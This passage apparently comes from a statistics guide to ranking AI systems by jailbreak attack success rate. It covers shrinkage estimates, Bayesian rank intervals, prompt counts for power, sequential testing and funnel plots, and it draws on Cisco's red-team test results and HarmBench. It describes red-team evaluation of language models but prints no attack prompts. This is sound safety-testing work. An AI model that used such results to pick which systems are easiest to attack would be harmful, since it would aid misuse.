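In Cisco's 2025 test, the six observed rates have an average of 68% and a variance of 0.0987. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0027 of that variance, which leaves 0.0960, or a standard deviation of 31 points. The sum a + b is only about 1.3, so each system's own rate gets a weight of 0.975. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate moves from 36% to 37%, and DeepSeek R1's from 100% to 99%. The order can't change, because every system was tested on the same number of prompts and so has the same weight.

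Another method, maximum likelihood, picks the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Both methods produce a single best guess, and a tester who plugs it into the formula treats it as certain, even though a guess based on five or six systems is very uncertain. Even if the tester knew six true rates exactly, a 95% interval for the group's standard deviation would run from 0.62 to 2.45 times the sample value, assuming roughly normal true rates. The table shows how this uncertainty affects systems A and B if the sample value is 7.8 points and the group mean stays at 15%.

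| Standard deviation between systems | a + b | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 points | 53 | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| 7.8 points | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| 19.1 points | 2.5 | 6.1% | 8.2% |

The order of A and B reverses when a + b is 12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.9 points. That is well inside the interval, so we can't tell from six systems which of the two should have the lower estimate.

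Estimates of the variance between groups are also imprecise in real data. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared A-level results in one local authority and estimated the variance between schools at 4.06, with a standard error of 3.2. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, in eight schools, where the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance between schools is zero. Using that value would give all eight schools the same estimated effect, although their observed effects ranged from −3 to 28 points.

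A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by also putting a prior on a and b and averaging over their plausible values. For the eight schools, this gave estimates between 5 and 11 points, with the highest observed effect falling from 28 to 11. However, with so few groups, the prior on the spread can noticeably affect the answer.

### From posterior draws to ranks

The same analysis gives probabilities for the ranks. The tester uses a computer to do the following:

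1. Draw a plausible pair of values for a and b from their posterior distribution.
2. Draw a true rate for each system from Beta(a + S, b + n − S).
3. Rank the systems on the drawn rates.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

A system's probability of being the safest is the share of repetitions in which it ranks first. Its expected rank is its average rank across the repetitions, and its 95% Bayesian rank interval is the middle 95% of those ranks.

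This method, unlike ranking resampled data, first removes the part of the observed spread due to sampling error. If ten systems were identical, the estimated variance between them would often be close to zero, and the draws would then rank them in almost random order, as they should.

For two systems, a formula can replace the draws if their posterior distributions are roughly normal. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), which compares machine-learning methods over repeated runs, gives it as

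probability that A's true value is lower than B's = Φ((m_B − m_A)/√(V_A + V_B))

Here m and V are the posterior means and variances, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For systems A and B, the formula gives A a 44% probability of being safer, compared with 47% from the exact beta distributions. The approximation is slightly low because A's posterior distribution has a long upper tail.

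*Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a related method to place one new model among reference models. The tester first measures how likely each reference model is to answer each question correctly. Two imaginary references, one always wrong and one always right, mark the ends of the scale. The tester then applies Bayes' rule to the new model's answers to find the probability that it falls in each gap between neighbouring references. This method could suit a tester who wants to add one system to an existing ranking, with successful attacks replacing correct answers.

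### Why different criteria give different lists

There are several ways to rank the systems from posterior draws, and these sometimes produce different orders. Suppose a third system, C, has 18 successes on 200 prompts, and the group distribution is still Beta(3, 17).

| System | Successes | Posterior mean | Expected rank | Probability of being safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 20 | 10.0% | 2.02 | 38% |
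| B | 8 of 100 | 9.2% | 1.91 | 36% |
| C | 18 of 200 | 9.5% | 2.07 | 25% |

The order is B, C, A by posterior mean; B, A, C by expected rank; and A, B, C by probability of being safest. The orders differ because A's true rate is so uncertain, with a 95% Bayesian interval of 3% to 21%. A's wide distribution gives it a better chance of a very low rate, and so of being the safest, but it also includes high rates that raise A's posterior mean. Expected rank depends only on which system has the lower rate in each draw, not on the size of the difference, so A's high rates affect it less. A is safer than C in 50.7% of draws despite its higher mean.

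Gu and Koenker prove in *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) that ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of belonging to a top group when all measurements are normal and equally precise. Conflicts between the lists here come from unequal denominators. When all systems share one group distribution and one denominator, the three criteria in the table also agree, because more successes shift the whole posterior distribution upwards.

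When the lists differ, the choice between them should depend on what the reader needs. The posterior mean suits most buyers because the expected number of harmful outputs is proportional to the true rate. Ranking by the probability of being safest can place a system higher because it has been tested less. Under the Beta(3, 17) prior, an untested system has a 26% chance of being safer than B.

Gu and Koenker show how much the choice of ranking criterion can matter. In one example, 85% of the true values are −1, 10% are 0.5 and 5% are 5, and measurement precision varies. The task is to find the top 5% while keeping false selections to 10%. Ranking by the probability that a value is above zero finds 39% of the true top group, while ranking by the probability that it belongs to the top 5% finds 69%.

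Shrinkage has limits even when the group distribution is known exactly. If sampling error is as large as the real variation and both are normal, Gu and Koenker calculate that about 53% of the items selected as the top tenth don't belong there.

### Scottish health boards

Better rate estimates can make the ranks less certain. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared conception rates among girls aged 13 to 15 across Scotland's health boards from 1990 to 1992. They estimated each board's rate separately, then fitted a multilevel model with a normal distribution across boards and took 5,000 sets of posterior draws.

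The multilevel model moved the rates towards the average and narrowed their intervals, but the rank intervals were very wide. The firmest conclusions were that the Western Isles belonged in the lower quarter of the list, Highland and Lanark in the lower half, and four other boards in the top half. The model made the individual estimates more accurate but the ranks "even more uncertain", especially for the Western Isles. It had the same effect on the New York surgeons' ranks, and the number of surgeons placed confidently in one half of the list fell from five to two.

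Gelman and colleagues show algebraically why shrinkage makes the estimate of each rate more precise but the order of the rates harder to determine. For two groups with equally precise estimates, shrinkage multiplies the gap between them by the weight w but multiplies the standard deviation of that gap only by √w. With w at 0.5, the gap halves while its standard deviation falls by just 29%.

### Whether shrinkage can replace corrections for multiple comparisons

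Gelman and colleagues argue that a multilevel model usually makes corrections such as Bonferroni unnecessary. Those corrections leave the estimates unchanged and require stronger evidence for each difference. A multilevel model instead pulls the estimates closer together, most strongly when most of the variation looks like noise, which is when the risk of false differences is greatest. Gelman and colleagues also reject the usual aim of avoiding false differences between identical groups, because real groups are almost never identical. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong.

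They tested the argument by simulating the eight-schools study 1,000 times, comparing all 28 pairs of schools each time.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Share of these in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

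With the smaller spread, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model. The separate tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the simulation shows that shrinkage works as a correction but doesn't compare it with Bonferroni.

Gelman and colleagues compare the model with a method that controls the false discovery rate, using mathematics scores from American states. The model distinguished more pairs of states because the real differences between states are large. Part of the gain comes from a looser threshold, since they claimed a difference whenever 95% of draws agreed on its direction, which corresponds to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

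The built-in correction weakens as the spread between systems grows. Shrinkage multiplies the ratio of a gap to its standard deviation by √w. For six systems, the Bonferroni correction raises the required ratio from 1.96 to 2.94. Shrinkage has the same effect when w is 0.44, which happens when the standard deviation between systems is about 0.9 times the standard error of one system's rate. If the systems vary more than that, shrinkage is milder than Bonferroni.

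In Cisco's test, w is 0.975, so the model makes almost no correction. Under the fitted beta distribution, each of the three pairs that lost significance under Bonferroni is more than 99% likely to be in the observed order. A tester who trusts the model would therefore report 12 separated pairs instead of nine.

The main disagreement is over whether to trust the model that determines how far rates are pulled towards the average. Gelman and colleagues accept that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model", and their simulation drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. Gu and Koenker found that a wrong assumption about the group distribution can lead to a wrong estimate of the share of false discoveries. In their simulations, a shrinkage rule designed for normal distributions did well when the true values were nearly normal but missed many more of the top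 items when extreme values were common. They recommend estimating the shape of the distribution from the data, but their simulation of teacher rankings used 10,000 teachers, and it is almost impossible to estimate the shape from six systems.

Bonferroni limits the chance of a false claim for any set of true rates, while a multilevel model gives good results on average over sets of true rates drawn from its group distribution. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small AI evaluations, acknowledges the appeal of Bayesian methods for small samples but uses only non-Bayesian ones. For a published claim that one company's product is less safe than another's, Bonferroni or Holm is easier to defend because critics can't attribute the result to the choice of group distribution. A developer choosing between its own prototypes can reasonably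 rely on the multilevel model.

### Whether AI systems are exchangeable

A multilevel model with one group distribution assumes that the systems are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect any particular system to be safer than another. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter treat this assumption as a default for schools and hospitals, after suitable adjustments for differences in their pupils and patients, but it is harder to accept for AI systems.

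Models from the same developer often share training data and safety methods. In the nine single-turn results from Cisco's 2026 test, the two GPT models were only two points apart, and Nova Lite and Nova Micro were about one point apart. The nine rates have a standard deviation of 24 points overall but only about 13 around each developer's average. Knowing the developer therefore helps to predict the rate, although nine results are few and two of them come from one Grok model with different settings.

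If the tester treats versions of the same model as independent, a developer with many versions in the test dominates the group average, and the estimated rates for other companies' systems move towards that developer's results. The tester also overestimates how much the data reveal about the group distribution, because five versions of one model provide less information than five independent draws.

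Adding a developer level to the statistical model can help. Each version's estimated rate then moves towards its developer's average, and each developer's average moves towards the overall average. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* includes an extension of this kind for subgroups nested within larger groups. This approach needs several versions from several developers, which a test of six systems seldom has.

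Another option is to add known characteristics of the systems to the statistical model, so that each system's estimated rate moves towards the rate expected for its type. Goldstein (2014), in *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation*, describes this for schools, where the expected exam result depends on pupils' earlier scores. He warns that leaving out an important effect usually makes rankings misleading. For AI systems, the tester might include whether a separate filter checks the responses. Llewellyn and colleagues accounted for shared origins without pooling the systems. They sorted nine open models into three groups by training data, then compared designs within each group.

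A single beta distribution may not fit a set of systems that forms two clusters, one strongly defended and one weakly defended. If the clusters are far apart and similar in size, the estimated spread is large and the model hardly shrinks the rates. This does little harm, but the model doesn't use the fact that systems within a cluster are alike.

### When shrinkage treats a safe system unfairly

The harm is greater when one safe system is among many weak ones. Suppose nine systems have a true rate of 30% and one has a true rate of 2%. A beta distribution matched to the mean and spread of these rates has a mean of 27% and an a + b of about 27. If the safe system resists all 20 of its prompts, which happens in 67% of tests, its shrunken estimate is still 16%. A model that allows for two groups, one at 2% and one at 30%, would give an estimate of 2.3%, because a system from the weaker group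 would almost never resist 20 prompts in a row. But a tester would have to know about the two groups already, since one safe system is too little evidence of a second group.

Even when the group distribution is right, shrunken rates are less accurate than observed rates for systems far from the average. With a Beta(3, 17) distribution and 20 prompts, if a system's true rate is 2%, its observed rate is typically off by 3.1 percentage points and its shrunken rate by 6.7. Shrinkage is still more accurate on average because it improves the estimates for the many systems near the middle.

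The size of the penalty also depends on the number of prompts. A system with an observed rate of 5% gets an estimate of 10.0% if the tester ran 20 prompts and 6.7% if the tester ran 100. A small developer that can afford only a short test therefore looks worse than a large one with the same observed rate. The developer of a weak system, however, benefits from a short test, because 8 successes on 20 prompts shrink from 40% to 27.5%, while 40 on 100 shrink only to 35.8%.

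Shrinkage is a poor way to judge whether a single product meets a fixed limit, because the verdict would depend partly on other companies' products. It is also inappropriate when the tester knows of a relevant difference, such as a new safety filter, that the statistical model leaves out. Testers can partly check the shrunken rates by holding back some prompts. If the shrunken rates predict the results on those prompts better than the observed rates do, shrinkage is helping on average, though it may still give the wrong rate for a system unlike the rest.

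## How many prompts a ranking needs

A tester has to choose the number of prompts before testing starts, but the right number depends on which statistical test they will use and how many comparisons it will cover. Comparing two systems at the 5% level takes far fewer prompts than a full ranking of ten.

### Power

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when the true rates differ by a stated amount. Researchers often aim for 80%, which accepts a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size. For two systems tested on separate prompts, the number needed per system is

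n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates that the tester wants to tell apart. A 5% test needs an observed gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

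To tell a true rate of 20% from one of 30%:

- The variances are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which add up to 0.37.
- The squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01, and 0.37/0.01 = 37.
- 2.80² is 7.84, and 7.84 × 37 is about 290 prompts per system.

Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 310. The formula can be checked against *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which reports that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition. The formula gives 794, and a common variant that uses the average of the two rates for the significance threshold gives 796.

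In a ranking of ten systems, the Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26, so each system needs (3.26 + 0.84)² × 37, or about 620, prompts. Getting enough prompts may be a bigger obstacle than cost. HarmBench has only 400, so the tester would have to find or write more. Cisco's 2025 test cost less than $50 for 300 prompts, and at that price 620 prompts on each of ten systems would cost about $1,000.

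With 50 prompts per system, a test has only about a 21% chance of detecting the difference between true attack success rates of 20% and 30%. The standard error of the gap is 8.6 points, so an observed gap has to reach about 17 points to be significant. A test that does detect the ten-point gap will therefore overstate it by at least seven points.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest gap that would change a decision, not the gap the tester hopes to report. If a buyer would pay more for a system only when its attack success rate is at least 15 points lower, the tester doesn't need to plan for a gap of five points.

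The formula also works in reverse, to show which gaps a given number of prompts can detect with 80% power.

| Prompts per system | One pair, rates near 50% | One pair, lower rate 10% | All pairs of ten systems, rates near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 22 points | 41 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 15 points | 29 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 10 points | 21 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 6 points | 13 points |
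| 1,000 | 6 points | 4 points | 9 points |

The detectable gap is smaller at low rates because p(1 − p) is smaller there. Language researchers have known for some time that tests can have too little statistical power. Card and colleagues (2020) estimated in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a typical machine-translation test of about 2,000 examples had 75% power to detect a one-point gain on the field's standard score.

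### Shared prompts reduce the number

When both systems face the same prompts, the requirement depends on how often they disagree. Let d be the share of prompts on which the attack succeeds against exactly one of the two systems. The variance of the difference in score on one prompt is then d − (p₁ − p₂)², so

n = 7.84 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to true rates of 20% and 30%.

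| Share of prompts on which the systems disagree | Prompts for one pair | Prompts with Bonferroni for 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (unrelated weaknesses) | 290 | 620 |
| 30% | 230 | 490 |
| 20% | 150 | 320 |
| 14% | 100 | 220 |
| 10% (the lowest possible) | 70 | 150 |

The exact version of McNemar's test needs a few more prompts, for example nearly 80 instead of 70 in the last row. Even so, testing the systems on the same prompts can save more than half of the work with no drawback.

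A disagreement of 20% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two systems' results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of language models on ordinary ability tests. In many of those tests, the variance of the difference between two models was close to the variance of a single model's score, p(1 − p). This is half the variance expected if each model answered separate questions, so half as many questions are needed. Nobody has shown that the same rule holds for attack tests, where two developers may have defended against different attacks.

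The tester can estimate d from earlier results or a pilot, a small trial run before the main test. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. If two systems disagree on 10 of 50 pilot prompts, the Wilson interval for d is 11% to 33%, so the main test could need anywhere from about 80 to 250 prompts. Planning for a number near the top of that range is safer.

### More prompts or more attempts

Running each prompt several times also produces more data, but usually less information. If the tester runs n prompts K times each and averages the results, the variance of the rate is

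variance = between-prompt variance/n + within-prompt variance/(nK)

More prompts reduce both terms, while more attempts reduce only the second. (Counting a prompt as a success if any attempt works measures a different rate.)

Suppose a system's true attack success rate is 30%, so the variance for one response is 0.21. Suppose also that 0.14 of this comes from differences between prompts and 0.07 from variation among responses to the same prompt.

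| Design | Responses | Variance of the rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 1 attempt each | 50 | 0.0042 | 6.5 points |
| 50 prompts, 10 attempts each | 500 | 0.0029 | 5.4 points |
| 500 prompts, 1 attempt each | 500 | 0.0004 | 2.0 points |

With 50 prompts, even unlimited attempts could not bring the standard error below 5.3 points. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule that, for a fixed number of responses, the variance is lowest when each response is to a different prompt, provided that extra prompts are available and require no extra resources.

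Repeating attempts on the same prompts helps less when more of the variance is between prompts. Feng and colleagues model the chance of success on each prompt as a draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, which makes the between-prompt share of the variance 1/(a + b + 1). They found that common attacks often have a below 1 and b below 2, so the share is above a quarter. In one of their simulations, a was 0.4 and b was 4, so the share was only 19%. With those values, making ten attempts instead of one on each of 50 prompts would cut the standard error from 4.1 to 2.1 points, but making one attempt on each of 500 prompts would cut it to 1.3.

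Temperature also affects how reliable a single response is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once across the 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the prompt's usual label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. This is true for judging one prompt, but most of these errors average out in a rate over hundreds of prompts.

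Wang gives a better argument for repeating prompts. When two similar systems face the same prompts, the effect of prompts being easy or hard for both cancels out of the comparison, leaving mostly the randomness of individual responses. In Wang's data, this randomness usually exceeded the variation from the choice of questions.

If two systems have the variances in the table above and their chances of success on each prompt have a correlation of 0.9, the between-prompt variance of the difference is 2 × 0.14 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.028, and the within-prompt variance is 2 × 0.07 = 0.14. Detecting a ten-point gap then takes about 132 prompts with one attempt each, or about 33 prompts with ten attempts each. The second design needs 330 responses per system instead of 132, so it makes sense only when prompts are scarcer than responses.

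Repeats also help when the claim concerns only a fixed list of prompts. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) planned five runs on each of 880 programming tasks but made only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the pairs of runs rarely disagree, the unseen runs can't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 cases, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 runs drawn at random, with a median reduction of 31%. This gain disappears for claims about harmful requests in general, because those depend on the choice of prompts.

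### Independent sources

If all the prompts come from t templates with a correlation of r within each, the effective sample size cannot exceed t/r, however many prompts the tester writes. Ten templates with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to at most 33 independent prompts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether pilot data can predict this loss before an evaluation runs. The method estimates the correlation within sources from the pilot data, then uses the design effect to predict how much the standard deviation of the score will grow when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources. Qiu compared this prediction with the spread of scores over repeated draws from other data. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. A small open model attempted each problem 64 times, and each simulated test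 used 100 problems.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

All four designs take the same amount of testing and have equally wide ordinary intervals, so readers couldn't tell them apart from the published result. A pilot on 15 other source questions predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. The simple design effect predicted only 2.77. It ignores that the 100-template design uses a large part of the available templates, which makes its score less variable.

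Qiu also used public results from 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04, but drawing 40 tasks from two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase to within 3%, and results from three were nearly as accurate. Testers who already have prompt-level results from last year's systems can therefore plan this year's test without a pilot.

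Qiu recommends that a tester without such results run a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The mathematics pilot took 2,560 responses, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the estimate is used in many evaluations.

The findings may not carry over fully to attack tests. Qiu studied no attacks, and the mathematics results come from one model, so they don't show that one model's correlation can be used to plan another's test. The correction also failed for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts works, and many attack tests use a similar kind of score. With ten templates, the corrected 95% intervals for these mathematics scores covered the true score only 76% of the time.

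### Drawing the sample

A tester who can't run a whole benchmark should draw a random sample of its prompts before seeing any results, and give every system the same sample. Choosing prompts by hand, or replacing some after seeing the responses, would introduce a bias that no formula here corrects.

Stratifying the draw by type of harm makes the estimated success rate more precise. The tester divides the list into categories and draws at random from each in proportion to its size. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts ask for copyrighted text, so a stratified sample of 50 would include 12 or 13 of them. A simple random draw could easily include from 7 to 18.

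Stratifying prompts by category helps when success rates differ between categories. In Larsen's test, the models refused 79% to 93% of prompts overall but fully complied with 46% of requests for copyrighted text. Suppose a quarter of the prompts request copyrighted text, and attacks succeed on 70% of those and 20% of the rest, for an overall rate of 32.5%. With 50 prompts, stratifying removes the variance between the two categories and reduces the standard error from 6.6 percentage points to 5.9, about the same as running 64 prompts without stratifying.

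If the tester draws the same number of prompts from categories of different sizes, they have to weight each category by its share of the full list when calculating the overall rate. In Qiu's SWE-bench experiment, choosing projects with equal probability and taking an unweighted average gave a score three to four points too low.

### Adding prompts until a gap appears

Checking for a significant difference repeatedly as prompts are added makes a false positive more likely. If two systems are equally safe and a tester checks after every 50 prompts up to 250, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. With 20 checks, it is about 25%.

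The problem is larger in a ranking. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated their ranks 200 times as results came in. Methods designed for checking results once, at the 5% level, produced at least one false result in 30% to 51% of runs.

A group-sequential design, long used in clinical trials, allows several looks by making each one stricter. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. To tell 20% from 30% with 80% power and five looks, the tester would do the following:

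1. Fix the maximum at 360 prompts per system, in five batches of 72.
2. After each batch, test all the results so far.
3. Stop and claim a difference if the p-value is below 0.016.
4. If the fifth test is not significant either, report that the test found no difference.

The maximum of 360 prompts per system is higher than the 290 of a fixed test, but if the systems really differ by this much, the test would often stop early, after about 230 prompts per system on average. Equally safe systems would nearly always need all 360.

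*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the testing needed by 80%. The paper did not correct for comparing many pairs of models, so a tester who wants a ranking would also have to divide the 5% among the pairs.

Khosravi and Huo's own method covers all ranks at once and lets testers check the results after every prompt. For each pair of systems, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and, on each prompt, bets a fixed fraction that System A will prove safer than System B. The gambler wins the stake if the attack works only on B, loses it if the attack works only on A, and otherwise neither wins nor loses. If A is not safer, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20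 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore evidence at the 5% level that A is safer.

A gambler who stakes half the money on each bet passes the threshold of 20 after eight straight wins, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The full method averages the money held by five gamblers with different stakes, because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the two systems. With a Bonferroni correction for the 30 ordered pairs of six systems, the average has to reach 600. Khosravi and Huo instead test whole orderings of the systems, which finds at least as many differences.

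The tester can also stop running a system once the results settle the question about it, such as whether it belongs in the top three. The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the list of systems in advance and runs the prompts in random order.

Systems with similar attack success rates take many prompts to separate under any sequential design. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that close models may need almost the full set of questions. Early stopping mostly saves prompts on pairs whose success rates are far apart.

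### When 50 prompts are all there is

A tester with a tight budget can detect smaller gaps by testing fewer systems. Suppose the budget covers 500 responses and attack success rates are near 50%. With ten systems, each gets 50 prompts, and the smallest gap that the corrected tests can reliably detect is 41 points. With three systems, each gets about 167 prompts and there are only three pairs to compare, so the detectable gap falls to 18 points. If prompts are scarce and each system can have only 50, testing three systems instead of ten still lowers the detectable gap to 32 points.

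A tester can also compare each system with a fixed limit instead of with its rivals. If a system's true rate were 20%, five or fewer of 50 attacks would succeed in 4.8% of tests, so a tester can claim a rate below 20% for any system with at most five successful attacks. A system with a true rate of 8% would pass this test 79% of the time, and one at 5% would pass 96% of the time. Ten systems need ten such tests instead of 45 pairwise comparisons, but keeping the chance of any false claim among the ten below 5% lowers the maximum to two successful attacks.

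A test with few prompts can't show that an attack success rate is very low. To claim a rate below 5%, the tester needs 59 prompts without a single success. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 299 such prompts, and below 0.1% takes almost 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, argues that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

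A tester who can run only 50 prompts on each of many systems can still sort them into broad groups. Khosravi and Huo do this with tiers, counting one system as beating another only if the tests separate the two. An unbeaten system is in tier 1, and every other system is one tier below the lowest-placed system that beat it. Using the nine pairs in Cisco's test that remained separated after Bonferroni correction, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are in tier 1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o in tier 2, and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 in tier 3. The tests don't separate systems in the same tier, or some pairs in neighbouring tiers.

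## How to present and check a ranking

The same counts can look decisive or uncertain depending on how the tester displays them. The table shows what a reader could conclude about the six systems in Cisco's 2025 test from each of four displays. The last column describes a funnel plot, which compares each system's attack success rate with limits around a reference rate. Here the reference rate is the six systems' average of 68%, which gives 95% limits of 55% and 81%, and 99.8% limits of 48% and 88%.

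| System | Place in an ordered list | Rate and 95% interval | 95% rank interval | Position on a funnel plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1 | 26% (16% to 40%) | 1–2 | Below the 99.8% limit |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 36% (24% to 50%) | 1–3 | Below the 99.8% limit |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 64% (50% to 76%) | 2–4 | Inside the limits |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 86% (74% to 93%) | 3–6 | Above the 95% limit only |
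| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 96% (87% to 99%) | 4–6 | Above the 99.8% limit |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 | 100% (93% to 100%) | 4–6 | Above the 99.8% limit |

An ordered list is the most misleading way to present a ranking. It gives Llama's lead over R1 the same weight as o1-preview's lead over R1, although the first is two prompts and the second is 37. Rates with intervals show how large the gaps are, but readers will compare the intervals by eye and miss some real differences. Rank intervals show which places remain possible for each system, but not how serious a wrong choice would be. For a small test, a table with the counts, the rates with their intervals and the rank intervals gives a buyer nearly everything they need.

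For readers without statistical training, Goldstein suggests another display, which shows the probability that each option ranks first, second and so on. In his example with three schools, the chances of ranking first were 44%, 33% and 23%. The same display for two AI systems would show, assuming flat priors, about an 86% probability that o1-preview has a lower true attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

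### How a funnel plot works

The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). According to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, funnel plots have become the standard way to compare clinical results in Britain's National Health Service. In 2013, they contributed to the decision to restart children's heart surgery at a hospital in Leeds.

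*Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists four components: an indicator, a target, a measure of precision and control limits. For an attack test, the indicator is the attack success rate, plotted on the vertical axis. The target is a reference rate, drawn as a horizontal line. It can be the group average or a fixed standard, such as the highest rate a buyer will accept. The number of prompts measures precision and goes on the horizontal axis. The control limits are curves on either side of the reference line:

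limits = reference rate ± 1.96 × √(reference rate × (1 − reference rate)/n)

For a reference rate of 20% and 50 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 11.1 points, so the 95% limits are 8.9% and 31.1%. The curves move closer together as the number of prompts grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. A second pair of curves, about three standard errors from the reference rate, marks the 99.8% limits.

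| Prompts | Approximate 95% limits | Successes inside the exact 95% limits | Chance that a system with a true rate of 30% is above the exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% to 37.5% | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 5 to 16 | 32% |
| 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 12 to 28 | 62% |

The exact limits come from the binomial distribution. A system whose true rate is 20% has at most a 2.5% chance of scoring above the upper limit and at most a 2.5% chance of scoring below the lower one. The exact and approximate limits can disagree in small tests. For example, a result of 8 successes on 20 prompts (40%) is outside the approximate limits but inside the exact ones.

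A funnel plot is most useful when systems were tested on different numbers of prompts. In the shrinkage example, attacks succeeded on one of 20 prompts for system A (5%) and eight of 100 for system B (8%), so an ordered list puts A first. On a funnel plot with a reference rate of 20%, A is inside the exact limits and B is below them, so only B's result shows a true rate below 20%.

When every system faces the same number of prompts, all the points on a funnel plot lie on one vertical line, and only one value of each limit matters. An ordinary chart of rates with those limits drawn as horizontal lines would give the same information. Six systems are also too few for the pattern of points to mean much. *Hospital Mortality* illustrates the method with 19 hospitals and adds 21 simulated ones because funnel plots become more powerful with more points.

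A funnel plot compares each system with the reference, not with the other systems. In Cisco's test, Gemini is inside the limits and GPT-4o is above the upper 95% limit, but the difference between the two isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction. The 95% limits also aren't adjusted for multiple comparisons. If 20 systems all had a true rate of 20% and faced 50 separate prompts each, at least one would be outside the exact 95% limits in about 49% of tests. The 99.8% limits reduce that to 4% or less.

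A system whose point falls inside the limits may still differ from the average. With 50 prompts, a system with a true rate of 30% usually goes unnoticed (last column of the table). Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about Dutch intensive care units in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*. A unit can stay inside the limits every year while its death rate is too high for reasons other than chance.

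### Overdispersion

Sometimes far more points lie outside the limits than chance can explain. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and one way to measure it is

φ = average of [(observed rate − reference rate)/standard error]²

If all the true rates equal the reference rate, φ is close to 1. A larger value means the true rates differ or the results vary more than the binomial distribution allows, for instance because the prompts come in families.

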